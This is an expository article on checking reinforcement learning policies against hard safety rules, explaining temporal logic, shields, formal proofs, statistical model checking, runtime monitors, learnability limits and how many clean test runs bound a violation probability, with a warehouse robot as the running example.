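# Statistical Testing and Runtime Monitoring of Reinforcement Learning Systems under Hard Logical Constraints

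## Hard rules, learned policies and the ways of checking them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Over many such steps, training produces a policy, a function that chooses the next action based on what the program observes. A run is one complete episode of the policy acting in its environment. Programs trained this way have mastered Go, and engineers have applied the method to driving, manufacturing, trading and health care. According to the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the method by itself doesn't guarantee safety, either during training or afterwards.

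Some safety requirements allow no exceptions. For example, a warehouse robot that carries goods from the shelves to a packing station may have to drive through a crossing that people on foot also use. The robot must never be in the crossing while a person is in it. A state here consists of the robot's position and speed and the positions of the people nearby. The actions are to drive on, brake or turn. The designers might award 10 points for a delivery and deduct one point for every second on the way, so that faster policies score higher. They can also deduct points for sharing the crossing with a person, but a policy that breaks the rule can still have the higher average score. Suppose waiting at the crossing adds five seconds to every run, and driving straight through has a 1% chance of a 100-point penalty. Driving straight through then scores higher, because it loses an average of one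 point per run instead of five.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write as

M = (S, A, P, r, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to the next state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the warehouse, P contains all the uncertainty, such as whether a person steps out from behind a shelf or the wheels slip on a wet floor. Training looks for a policy with a high average total of discounted rewards.

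Once the designers fix the policy, no choices remain and each run is a random draw. The violation probability is the chance that a run breaks the rule under stated operating conditions, meaning the distribution of situations the robot meets in use. It has a definite value even if no one can compute it.

### Writing the rule down

A program that checks the robot needs the rule in a form without ambiguity. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences of states. In its most common version, linear temporal logic, the warehouse rule reads

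G ¬(robot in crossing ∧ person in crossing)

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The operator "always", written G for "globally", requires the condition that follows it to hold at every step of the run. The operator "eventually", written F, requires a condition to hold at one or more steps, so "F delivered" is true if the goods arrive at some point in the run. The operator "until", written U, joins two conditions. For example, "¬(robot in crossing) U (gate closed)" is true if the gate closes at some step and the robot stays out of the crossing at every step before that. If the gate never closes, the formula is false, even if the robot never enters the crossing. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of defining the other two operators from "until", with "eventually φ" as "true until φ" and "always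 φ" as "not eventually not φ".

The warehouse rule is a safety formula, which means that every violation occurs within a finite part of the run and nothing later can undo it. One second with the robot and a person in the crossing together violates the rule. "F delivered" is not a safety formula, because after any finite wait the delivery might still come. This difference limits which rules a monitor can decide. Safety formulas can also involve timing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

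### Zero violations and low average cost

A hard rule is a logical constraint that every run must satisfy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), a paper on training under such rules, requires the policy to have zero probability of producing a run with an unsafe step. Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker condition, the cost constraint. Designers define a cost c(s, a) for unsafe behaviour, add it up over the run as they do rewards, and require the average total to stay below a limit d.

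A policy can satisfy the cost constraint and still break the hard rule. Suppose each second that the robot shares the crossing with a person has a cost of 1, without discounting, and the limit on the average cost is 0.1 per run. If 990 of 1,000 runs are clean and the other 10 contain four shared seconds each, the total cost is 40 and the average is 0.04. The policy satisfies the cost constraint but breaks the hard rule in 1% of runs, or about five times a day in a warehouse with 500 daily runs. A policy that shares the crossing for one second in each of 40 runs out of 1,000 has the same average cost but four times the violation probability.

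Limits in research practice can be much looser. Wagner and colleagues cite a limit of 25 as typical in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for testing safe learning methods. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy that averages 25 unsafe steps per run meets that limit. Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits for things like battery use or wear, where some cost is tolerable, but reject them where any violation is a catastrophe. A limit of zero removes the gap, because costs are never negative and so an average of zero means that no run has a positive cost. But Wagner and colleagues report that existing training methods work poorly with a zero limit. Some produce policies that still violate it, and others produce policies so cautious that they hardly complete the task.

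A violation probability of zero may be the wrong target for a machine in the physical world. A delivery drone may be unable to rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a low risk may have to be acceptable in such cases. The warehouse rule has the same difficulty. It is broken whenever a person walks into the crossing while the robot is inside, regardless of who is at fault. If nothing stops people from doing that, the only policy with a violation probability of zero is one that never uses the crossing. Some designers therefore require only that the probability of failure stay below a small number δ. This can be stricter than a limit on average cost, because a short violation counts as much as a long one, but it still allows some violations. With either target, designers have to find out how far a given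 policy's violation probability is from zero.

### Four activities called verification

Leucker and Schallhart (2008) note in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* that the IEEE defines verification to include any technique suitable for showing that a system meets its specification. In work on learned policies, the word covers at least four activities, and a claim that someone has "verified" a policy means little unless we know which one they carried out.

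| Activity | What it needs | What it can yield for the warehouse robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof over all behaviours | The policy itself, the rule, and a model of how the robot and people move | "In this model, no run breaks the rule", or a run that does |
| Enforcement by a shield | The rule and a model of everything relevant to safety, but not the policy | "Whatever the policy proposes, the rule holds, if the model is right" |
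| Testing by sampled runs | A way to run the policy many times under realistic conditions | "With 95% confidence, at most 1 run in 1,000 breaks the rule under these conditions" |
| Monitoring in use | The rule and live readings of who is in the crossing | "This run has not broken the rule so far", or an alarm |

**Proof.** Most tools for proving things about a neural network check one decision at a time. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the user specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the tool determines whether any of those inputs produces an unsafe output. For the robot, the inputs could be all sensor readings within a noise margin of "person ahead", and the unsafe output would be the command to drive on. This check needs no model of the environment, but it proves nothing about whole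 runs, because a policy that is sound at each step can still end in a violation as small errors build up. A proof about whole runs must include the environment, whose dynamics must be known or at least conservatively approximated.

The computation is slow even for single decisions. The problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the unsafe inputs of one aircraft collision-avoidance network. An approximate method covered about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds with a small error. Its result is useful for debugging but is not a proof.

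Probabilistic model checking can compute the violation probability itself when the environment is small enough to write out in full. The tool starts from the first state, looks up the policy's action in every state the system can reach, and calculates the probability on the resulting network of states. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used this technique to check small policies whose weights a language model had written. In one of six attempts at a rule about fuel reserves, the language model revised a policy until it agreed with the optimal action in 98.4% of the states in a dataset, but model checking showed that the revised policy broke the rule. High agreement with optimal actions is evidently a poor guide to whether a policy obeys a rule, because the few bad decisions may occur in the very states where the rule applies.

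A **shield** is a component that blocks actions which could lead to a violation, according to a model of the environment. It checks the policy's actions before they reach the motors, but does not examine the policy itself. To build one, engineers mark the unsafe states in the model and work backwards, marking every state from which the environment can force a violation whatever the system does, until there are no more to add. The shield permits only actions that keep the system out of the marked states.

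Suppose the robot moves one cell per second and, after a command to brake, rolls one more cell before it stops. If it is moving and is one cell short of the crossing, it will be inside a second later, whatever the policy chooses. If a person can step in during that second, the state is dangerous. Two cells short, the robot can still brake in time, so the state is safe, but the shield blocks driving on because that would lead to the dangerous state. The shield therefore has to block some actions that look harmless when the robot takes them. If the model allows people to step in at any time, the shield will keep the robot out of the crossing forever. The engineers can install a gate that keeps people out while the robot passes, and add it to the model. The robot can then cross when the gate is closed and the crossing is empty, and the guarantee holds as long as the real gate keeps people out.

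A shield's guarantee is therefore certain only if its model of the environment is accurate. A shield also cannot correct a camera that mistakes a person for a trolley. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics as exactly as shields usually require. They estimate the dynamics from data and build a shield that works for every model consistent with the estimate. This shield guarantees a minimum probability of obeying the rule, with high confidence rather than certainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a complete model by training a component to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. Training was considerably safer in the experiments, but this result is not a guarantee.

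Shields that tolerate some risk can also fail to enforce their risk limit. A common design allows any action after which the system could still keep the remaining risk below the threshold. In an example from the review of shields, the limit is 0.1 over four steps, and any policy that takes a certain risky action at most once stays within it. The shield allows that action at every step, because acting cautiously afterwards would always keep the remaining risk low enough. A policy that keeps taking the action therefore exceeds the limit.

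Neither testing by sampled runs nor monitoring establishes that a violation is impossible, because both work only from runs that have taken place.

Statistical model checking is a systematic form of testing in which engineers simulate a finite number of runs, check each against the formal rule, and use statistics to infer whether the system satisfies it (Legay and Delahaye, 2010, *Statistical Model Checking*). They don't need to inspect the policy's internals or specify the environment's probabilities, as long as a simulator or the real machine can produce runs. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) aims for a robot controller with no violations in any scenario. After a test with no violations, it certifies only that, with a stated confidence, the violation probability is at most ε, where ε is greater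 than zero. This certificate applies to runs of a fixed length, with starting positions and disturbances drawn from the sampled distribution.

The weaker statement can cover more starting conditions. For a small four-rotor drone, Curcio and colleagues used sampling to verify a region of starting conditions 224 times as large as the one a mathematical certificate covered. But sampling can miss rare violations. A policy that breaks the rule once in a million runs has about a 99% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without a violation.

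**Monitoring.** A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system against a rule and raises an alarm or triggers a response. It needs readings of the quantities in the rule, but no model of the environment and no access to the policy's internals. For a rule of the form "always not p", Leucker and Schallhart describe a monitor that reports a violation as soon as p occurs and otherwise returns "inconclusive", because the next observation might still be a violation. On the warehouse floor, it would therefore never return "the rule holds". *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) describes monitoring as giving precise information about one execution but limited coverage. An alarm at the moment of violation is too late for the person in the crossing, so a useful monitor has to warn earlier and pass control to a fallback controller, a simpler and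 trusted program that might only brake.

Monitoring observes the system as it runs, whereas proofs and shields depend on a model and sampled runs often come from a simulator. A monitor can check the assumptions behind these methods as well as the rule itself. If the warehouse shield's guarantee depends on people staying behind a closed gate, a monitor on the gate can report the first person who climbs over it, so the engineers know that the guarantee no longer applies.

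## What learning theory says about guaranteeing a rule

A reinforcement learning program learns from a finite number of interactions with its environment. For most rules in temporal logic, no finite number is enough to guarantee a good policy unless the developers already know something about the environment.

The usual guarantee in learning theory is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The developers pick two small positive numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of obeying the rule is within ε of the best chance any policy could have. It must do this in every environment, and the number of interactions may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

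### Two environments that look the same

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a pair of environments to show the problem. Each has a starting state g, a good state h and a bad state q. The rule is "never reach q", written G ¬q in LTL. At g, the system can take action a₁ or a₂, and once it reaches h or q, it stays there forever.

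| Action at g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | Moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays at g | Moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays at g |
| a₂ | Moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays at g | Moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays at g |

In Environment 1, a policy that always takes a₁ is certain to obey the rule, while one that always takes a₂ is certain to break it, however small p is, because the policy keeps taking a₂ until the transition occurs. In Environment 2, the outcomes are reversed.

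Suppose the system has not yet left g. The algorithm's data then consist entirely of entries such as "took a₁, stayed at g" and "took a₂, stayed at g". These entries are equally likely in both environments, so the algorithm must respond in the same way in both. But no policy is good in both, because a policy's chance of ending in q in Environment 1 equals its chance of ending in h in Environment 2. In at least one of the environments, the algorithm will therefore choose a good policy no more than half the time.

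The probability that the system leaves g at least once in N interactions is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100,000, this bound is about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases the algorithm has to guess, so its chance of returning a good policy is at most about 55% in one of the two environments.

Collecting more data helps only if someone knows how much to collect. Yang and colleagues derive a minimum of

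N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 5% and p = 10⁻⁶, this is about 2.3 million interactions. For p = 10⁻⁹, it is about 2.3 billion. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N works for every environment. The algorithm could instead continue until the system left g, but it would never stop in an environment where neither action ever leads out of g.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on the pair, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. For each value, the chance of getting a near-optimal policy rose towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. A developer who doesn't know p can't tell whether a training run was long enough.

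### Which rules are learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula of linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable by reinforcement learning if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, "The gate is closed for the first two steps" is finitary. "The robot and a person are never in the crossing together" is not, because the first violation can come at any step. "The goods eventually arrive" isn't finitary either.

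The proof extends the two-environment argument to every other non-finitary formula. Each such formula has a run whose verdict could still change no matter how long the run has lasted. For example, a robot that circles the warehouse forever without incident satisfies the crossing rule, but a violation could follow any number of circuits. If g and h stand for uneventful circuits and q for a violation, the pair of environments becomes a counterexample for the crossing rule. Conversely, a finitary formula can be turned into an ordinary reward task of fixed length, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

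Real runs end, so developers can often make a rule finitary by adding a time limit. If every warehouse run lasts 600 steps, the rule can be "Never share the crossing during the first 600 steps." This rule is finitary, so a PAC guarantee is possible, because the time limit restricts how much an overlooked transition can raise the probability of a violation. A transition with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per step adds at most 0.06 percentage points to the violation probability of a run, so an algorithm that misses it can still be within ε = 0.1% of the best policy.

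This guarantee is weaker than a hard rule. In a warehouse with 500 runs a day, a 0.06% violation rate means about two violations a week. The PAC definition requires ε to be greater than zero, and no finite amount of experience justifies setting it to zero, because an action that has been harmless 100,000 times may still have a tiny chance of causing a violation. With a time limit, developers can therefore get a small violation probability with high confidence, which is also the most that testing can provide.

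### Ways around the theorem

The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows nothing about the transition probabilities, and some knowledge of them is enough to restore the guarantee. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give an algorithm for omega-regular objectives, a class of rules about infinite runs that includes all of linear temporal logic. The developers must supply the recurrence time T, which is roughly how long a run must last before it shows what the system will do forever. The system eventually enters a group of states that it can never leave and within which it keeps returning to every state. T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run visits every state of such a group twice. Where several policies are possible, T is the largest such value among policies that choose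 actions based only on the current state.

The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Once it has tried an action often enough, it estimates its transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. Until then, it assumes that the action is certain to lead to success, so that the computed policy will try it. It repeatedly computes the best policy under these assumptions, runs it for T steps and updates the counts. It stops when the current policy can no longer reach, within T steps, an action that still needs more trials. The number of samples grows only polynomially with T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

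Few developers would know T, the recurrence time. Perez and colleagues show that the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min, gives an upper bound on T, but for ten states, a p_min of 1% and ε = 0.1, that bound is about 6 × 10²¹ steps. The true value may be far smaller, but developers would need another way to establish that. Knowing p_min is also a strong assumption for a safety case. The developers would have to assume that nothing relevant happens with a probability below, say, one in a million, and rare events are what they are unsure about.

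Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, avoid this assumption with an algorithm for rules of the form "eventually reach the goal". At stage k, the algorithm guesses that p_min is 1/2ᵏ and sets ε and δ to the same value. Once the guess is at or below the true value, which happens at stage 20 if that value is 10⁻⁶, each stage gives a valid PAC guarantee. With probability 1, there is some later stage after which every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. But a developer cannot use this result to decide when to stop, because that stage depends on the unknown environment and appears only in the proof.

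Another option is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps get scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward meets this condition because distant rewards add almost nothing to the score. "Never share the crossing" fails it because two runs can be identical for any number of steps before one breaks the rule and scores 0 while the other scores 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Yang and colleagues use it to show that three objectives from earlier research are learnable, including a discounted relative of temporal logic.

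This solution guarantees a different rule from the original hard rule, because discounting gives later violations less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, an event at step 1,000 has about 0.004% of the weight of an event at the start. But if the robot hits a person, the injury is just as serious after twenty minutes as in the first second.

### The case for enforcement

All of these results concern a program that has to discover how its environment works. A shield starts from a model of the environment, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the model is right, safety no longer depends on the quality of the learned policy. The policy can be a network of any size, it can be half-trained, and the developers can replace it without redoing the proof. The rule also holds during training, when an unshielded program would be trying out dangerous actions.

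The backward search that builds a shield amounts to solving a game in which an opponent replaces chance and chooses among the outcomes that the model allows. The states that the search leaves unmarked form the winning region, where the system always has an action that lets it stay in the region whatever the opponent does.

According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, and current methods can handle environments with billions of states. The engineers can also leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. A shield for the crossing needs positions, speeds and the state of the gate, but not the packages' contents or the delivery address.

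A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and some common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, but it can disrupt training. If the policy chose to drive on and the shield braked instead, the training program should credit the resulting reward to braking.

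Shields can speed up learning. In one demonstration in the review of shields, a simulated drone learned to deliver packages near a second drone that might try to collide with it. With a shield, the first drone never broke the rule and learned the task in a fraction of the time it needed without one. But a very strict shield can slow learning if it keeps the program away from states it needs to explore to find the best policy.

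Treating the environment as an opponent can rule out every useful action, because an opponent may make the brakes fail on every attempt. Probabilistic shields use the actual probabilities and permit a limited risk. The common design checks each action separately, so it can exceed its own risk limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this problem by tracking risk across actions.

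Each run starts with a risk budget equal to the limit p. When the policy chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets may not exceed the current budget. No state may receive a budget below the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from that state, so an unsafe state always needs a budget of 1.

If the limit is 10% and an action fails 10% of the time, the unsafe state needs a budget of 1 and has a probability of 0.1, which uses up the entire limit. The other possible next state gets a budget of zero, so the shield will not permit the risky action again. In general, the average budget never rises above the limit p and every failed run ends with a budget of 1, so the probability of failure can't exceed p.

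The shield also leaves the best safe policy available if it uses the exact minimum failure probabilities. In tests on environments ranging from an 81-cell grid to a Pacman-style game with more than 100,000 states, the shielded programs stayed within their limits during and after training.

**Estimating the model.** The 2025 shield requires the exact probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions. In the 2026 paper *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build shields from estimated dynamics. They replace each probability with a confidence interval and make the shield safe for the worst values in the intervals. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required risk limit. Shields based on a single best estimate of each probability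 were available at once, but they often exceeded the limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

However, sampling can't show that a transition is impossible. If a transition hasn't occurred in 10,000 samples, a 95% confidence interval for its probability still extends to about 0.04%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that developers know either which transitions are possible or p_min. Either kind of knowledge gets around the learnability theorem, so robust shielding reduces what developers must know in advance but doesn't eliminate it.

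*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for safety even while the program is collecting data, but assumes that the states and possible transitions are known. *ProSh* (2025) needs no transition model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a trained component estimates the remaining risk, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

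### Controllers with a computer-checked proof

The shields described so far divide the world into a finite number of states, but cars and robots move continuously. A theorem prover can handle continuous motion directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) describe the system with a short program for the controller's choices and differential equations for its motion. In their simplest example, a car can accelerate or coast, for any length of time and in any order. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks a proof that the car will never roll backwards if it isn't rolling backwards at the start. The proof covers every speed, position and sequence of choices, which no finite list of test cases could do.

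The learning program tries to find the best of the actions that the proof allows, and the safety proof carries over to whatever policy results. Fulton and Platzer tried this on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, where the program learned safe policies more quickly than the same algorithm without the restriction.

The guarantee holds only while the real motion fits the equations. A runtime check derived from the proof detects when the motion stops fitting them. The program may then take any action, including ones not proved safe, and it tries to return to a situation that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer allow any action at this point because a proof about the wrong model is no reason to prefer the actions it permits.

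*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses several candidate models in case one is wrong. Each candidate has its own proof, and the program takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates. It drops a candidate when observations contradict it, and it can choose actions that help tell the candidates apart. This protects against a mistake about, say, tyre grip, but the proofs apply only if at least one candidate is accurate.

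### What stands in the way

The most common obstacle is building an accurate model. Engineers can measure a robot's braking distance with some confidence, but they can't model as reliably when a person will step out from behind a shelf. If they assume that people may do so at any time, the shield may keep the robot out of the crossing altogether. If they estimate the probability from data, they face the problem of transitions that haven't occurred yet. Fulton and Platzer regard gaps between the model and the real system as inevitable for physical systems in open environments.

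A trusted model may also have too many states to compute with. A robot on a grid of 20 by 20 cells has 400 positions. With ten people on the same grid, there are 400¹¹ combinations, or about 4 × 10²⁸, without counting speeds. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states is impractical at that size. Engineers can group states, but the shield then has to treat every state in a group as if it were as dangerous as the worst one, which can block many harmless actions.

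Developers without a usable shield could try to prove that the policy itself is safe, but verifying even single decisions is NP-hard. A proposed unsafe input can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A method that did would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe to be hard.

Counting the unsafe inputs is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this task is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. The paper's exact method checks whether a region contains both unsafe and safe inputs. If it does, the method cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way. For a toy network with two inputs, it counted 8,951 unsafe points on a grid of 10,201, or 87.7%. The number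 of regions grows so quickly that the method fails even on moderately large networks. The paper therefore also offers a randomised method that gives a lower bound on the unsafe share with a stated confidence.

These are worst-case results. Approximate methods can be much quicker, as they were on the collision-avoidance network, but they take longer on some other tasks. In the 2026 survey of policy verification, Marzari and colleagues report that one such method took 12.8 seconds on that network but 656 seconds on a task in which an aircraft must rejoin a formation, where it covered only about 79% of the unsafe inputs.

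Even an exact count of unsafe inputs wouldn't give the violation probability, because it weights every input in the region equally. A robot encounters some situations thousands of times a day and others once a year, so a network with very few unsafe inputs can be dangerous if those inputs come up often.

The count also concerns single decisions, while a proof about whole runs has to follow the policy and its environment through every step. Tools usually do this by calculating a set of states that is certain to contain every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each calculation adds some slack, so after many steps the set may include collisions that could never happen. Splitting the set into smaller pieces reduces the slack but multiplies the work. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long runs as an open problem, since worst-case methods tend either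 to miss them or to exaggerate them greatly. Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the proof must cover every internal state that earlier steps could have produced.

Developers are therefore left with testing and monitoring when they have no trusted model of the safety-relevant environment from which they can compute a shield, and the policy is too large, or its runs too long, for a direct proof. Training can't provide the guarantee unless someone knows which transitions are possible or how rare they can be. Often this applies to only part of a system. The warehouse engineers could shield the robot's braking with a model of its wheels and the gate, but they would still have to measure how often its camera fails to detect a person.

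## What a sample of test runs can show

Suppose the warehouse engineers have a policy that they can neither shield nor prove safe. They stop training it, run the robot 10,000 times under realistic conditions and see no violation. A policy that often broke the rule would be unlikely to produce such a record, so the engineers can put an upper limit on the violation probability, though they can't conclude that it is zero.

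### The bound after a clean test

Let p be the unknown violation probability. One run is clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers look for the value of p at which a clean record has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% confidence bound. A policy with a higher violation probability would pass the test less than 5% of the time. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

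For 10,000 clean runs, meaning runs without a violation, the upper bound on the probability of a violation is 3 in 10,000 per run. A warehouse with 1,000 runs a day could still have a violation about every three days. At a probability of one in a million, it would have one violation in just under three years, on average. To show that the probability is below that level, the engineers need about 3 million clean runs, which would take a robot making 1,000 runs a day more than eight years.

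Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra test runs than lowering the bound. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 2.3 times as many clean runs, while lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

A test with violations can also give a bound. The bound is the value of p at which there is a 5% chance of seeing that many violations or fewer. To get a bound below one in a million, the engineers need about 4.7 million runs if one violation occurs, 6.3 million if two occur and 7.8 million if three occur.

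But they have to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose they plan 3 million runs and extend the test to 4.7 million if one violation occurs. A policy with a violation probability of exactly one in a million then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

The calculation is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends for tests of fixed length. The paper found that many statistical model checking tools use methods that are wrong more often than their stated confidence allows. One is the textbook Wald interval, which takes the observed share of violations and adds a margin based on the estimated spread. After a test with no violations, the share and the margin are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero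 and wrongly implies that the policy has been proved safe.

### Estimating a rare probability

Engineers often want an estimate of p and not only an upper limit. A common formula for the number of runs comes from an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959 and Hoeffding later generalised:

n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

Here e is the largest acceptable error and d is the acceptable chance of a larger one. For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the formula gives 18,445 runs. The formula works for every value of p, including ½, where the outcomes vary most.

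An absolute error of this kind is useless for rare events. If all 18,445 runs are clean, the estimate is zero plus or minus 0.01, which allows up to ten violations a day in a warehouse with 1,000 daily runs. The zero-violation bound for the same data is about 1.6 in 10,000, roughly 60 times lower. Making e small enough is impractical because the number of runs grows with 1/e². An error of one in a million would take 1.8 trillion runs, while 3 million clean runs are enough to show that p is below one in a million.

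A more useful target is an error of 10% of p itself. In n runs, engineers expect np violations, and the typical relative error of their estimate is about 1/√(np), so they need about 100 violations for a 10% error. To estimate a probability near 10⁻ʳ, they therefore need about 10ʳ⁺² samples (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*), or 100 million runs for a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling can reduce the number by making dangerous situations more common in the test.

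### Stopping early

A fixed-length test wastes runs on a bad policy. If the robot breaks the rule twice in its first 50 runs, the engineers learn little from the other 9,950. But they can't recompute a 95% interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues explain that the interval's width depends on the same data as the estimate, so stopping when it is narrow favours some results over others. The interval then no longer has 95% confidence, even if it would with a fixed number of runs.

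In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets engineers check the results after every run. The engineers choose an acceptable violation probability, say 1 in 10,000, and an unacceptable one, say 1 in 1,000. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) uses the usual name for the gap between the two, the indifference region. A policy whose violation probability lies in this region may pass or fail.

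After each run, the engineers calculate how probable the results so far would be under a bad policy and divide that by how probable they would be under a good one. A violation multiplies this ratio by 10, because a bad policy is ten times as likely to produce one. A clean run multiplies it by about 0.9991. To keep the chances of rejecting a good policy and accepting a bad one at about 5% each, the engineers reject the policy when the ratio reaches 19 and accept it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

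Two violations in the first 1,844 runs are enough to reject a policy. A policy that breaks the rule in 1% of runs is therefore rejected after about 200 runs on average. Accepting a policy takes at least 3,270 runs without a violation, and one violation along the way adds another 2,557 runs.

A better design could hardly reduce the number of runs needed to accept a good policy. If a test accepted policies after fewer than 2,995 clean runs, a policy that breaks the rule once in 1,000 runs would have more than a 5% chance of passing. Each clean run is weak evidence because bad policies produce clean runs almost as often as good ones do.

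### A billion hours

Some safety requirements are far stricter than one violation in a million runs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

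A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A system that just meets the requirement would fail once in that time on average, and the zero-failure bound requires three times as long without a failure. Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, with a stricter requirement of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. They calculated that with ten copies of the system running at once, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average, and that with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

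Simulation can speed this up. If 10,000 simulated copies each run 100 times faster than real time, they complete a billion hours in about six weeks. Butler and Finelli doubted that critical control systems could gain much from faster testing, because flight software already has to respond ten or more times a second and someone must also check each answer. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that very long tests on emulators had become feasible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run was correct. For a learned policy, another doubt is whether the simulated people and sensors behave like real ones.

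Combining several systems does not remove the need for long tests either, because a test of reasonable length cannot confirm that their failures are independent. Suppose three policies vote on every action, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But the true rate of joint failures could be one in 100,000 hours, and a year of testing would probably still reveal none. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Policies trained in the same simulator may be even more alike, since none of them has encountered what the simulator leaves out.

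How far can a clean record be projected into the future? Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no prior knowledge of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of seeing t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reaches 50%.

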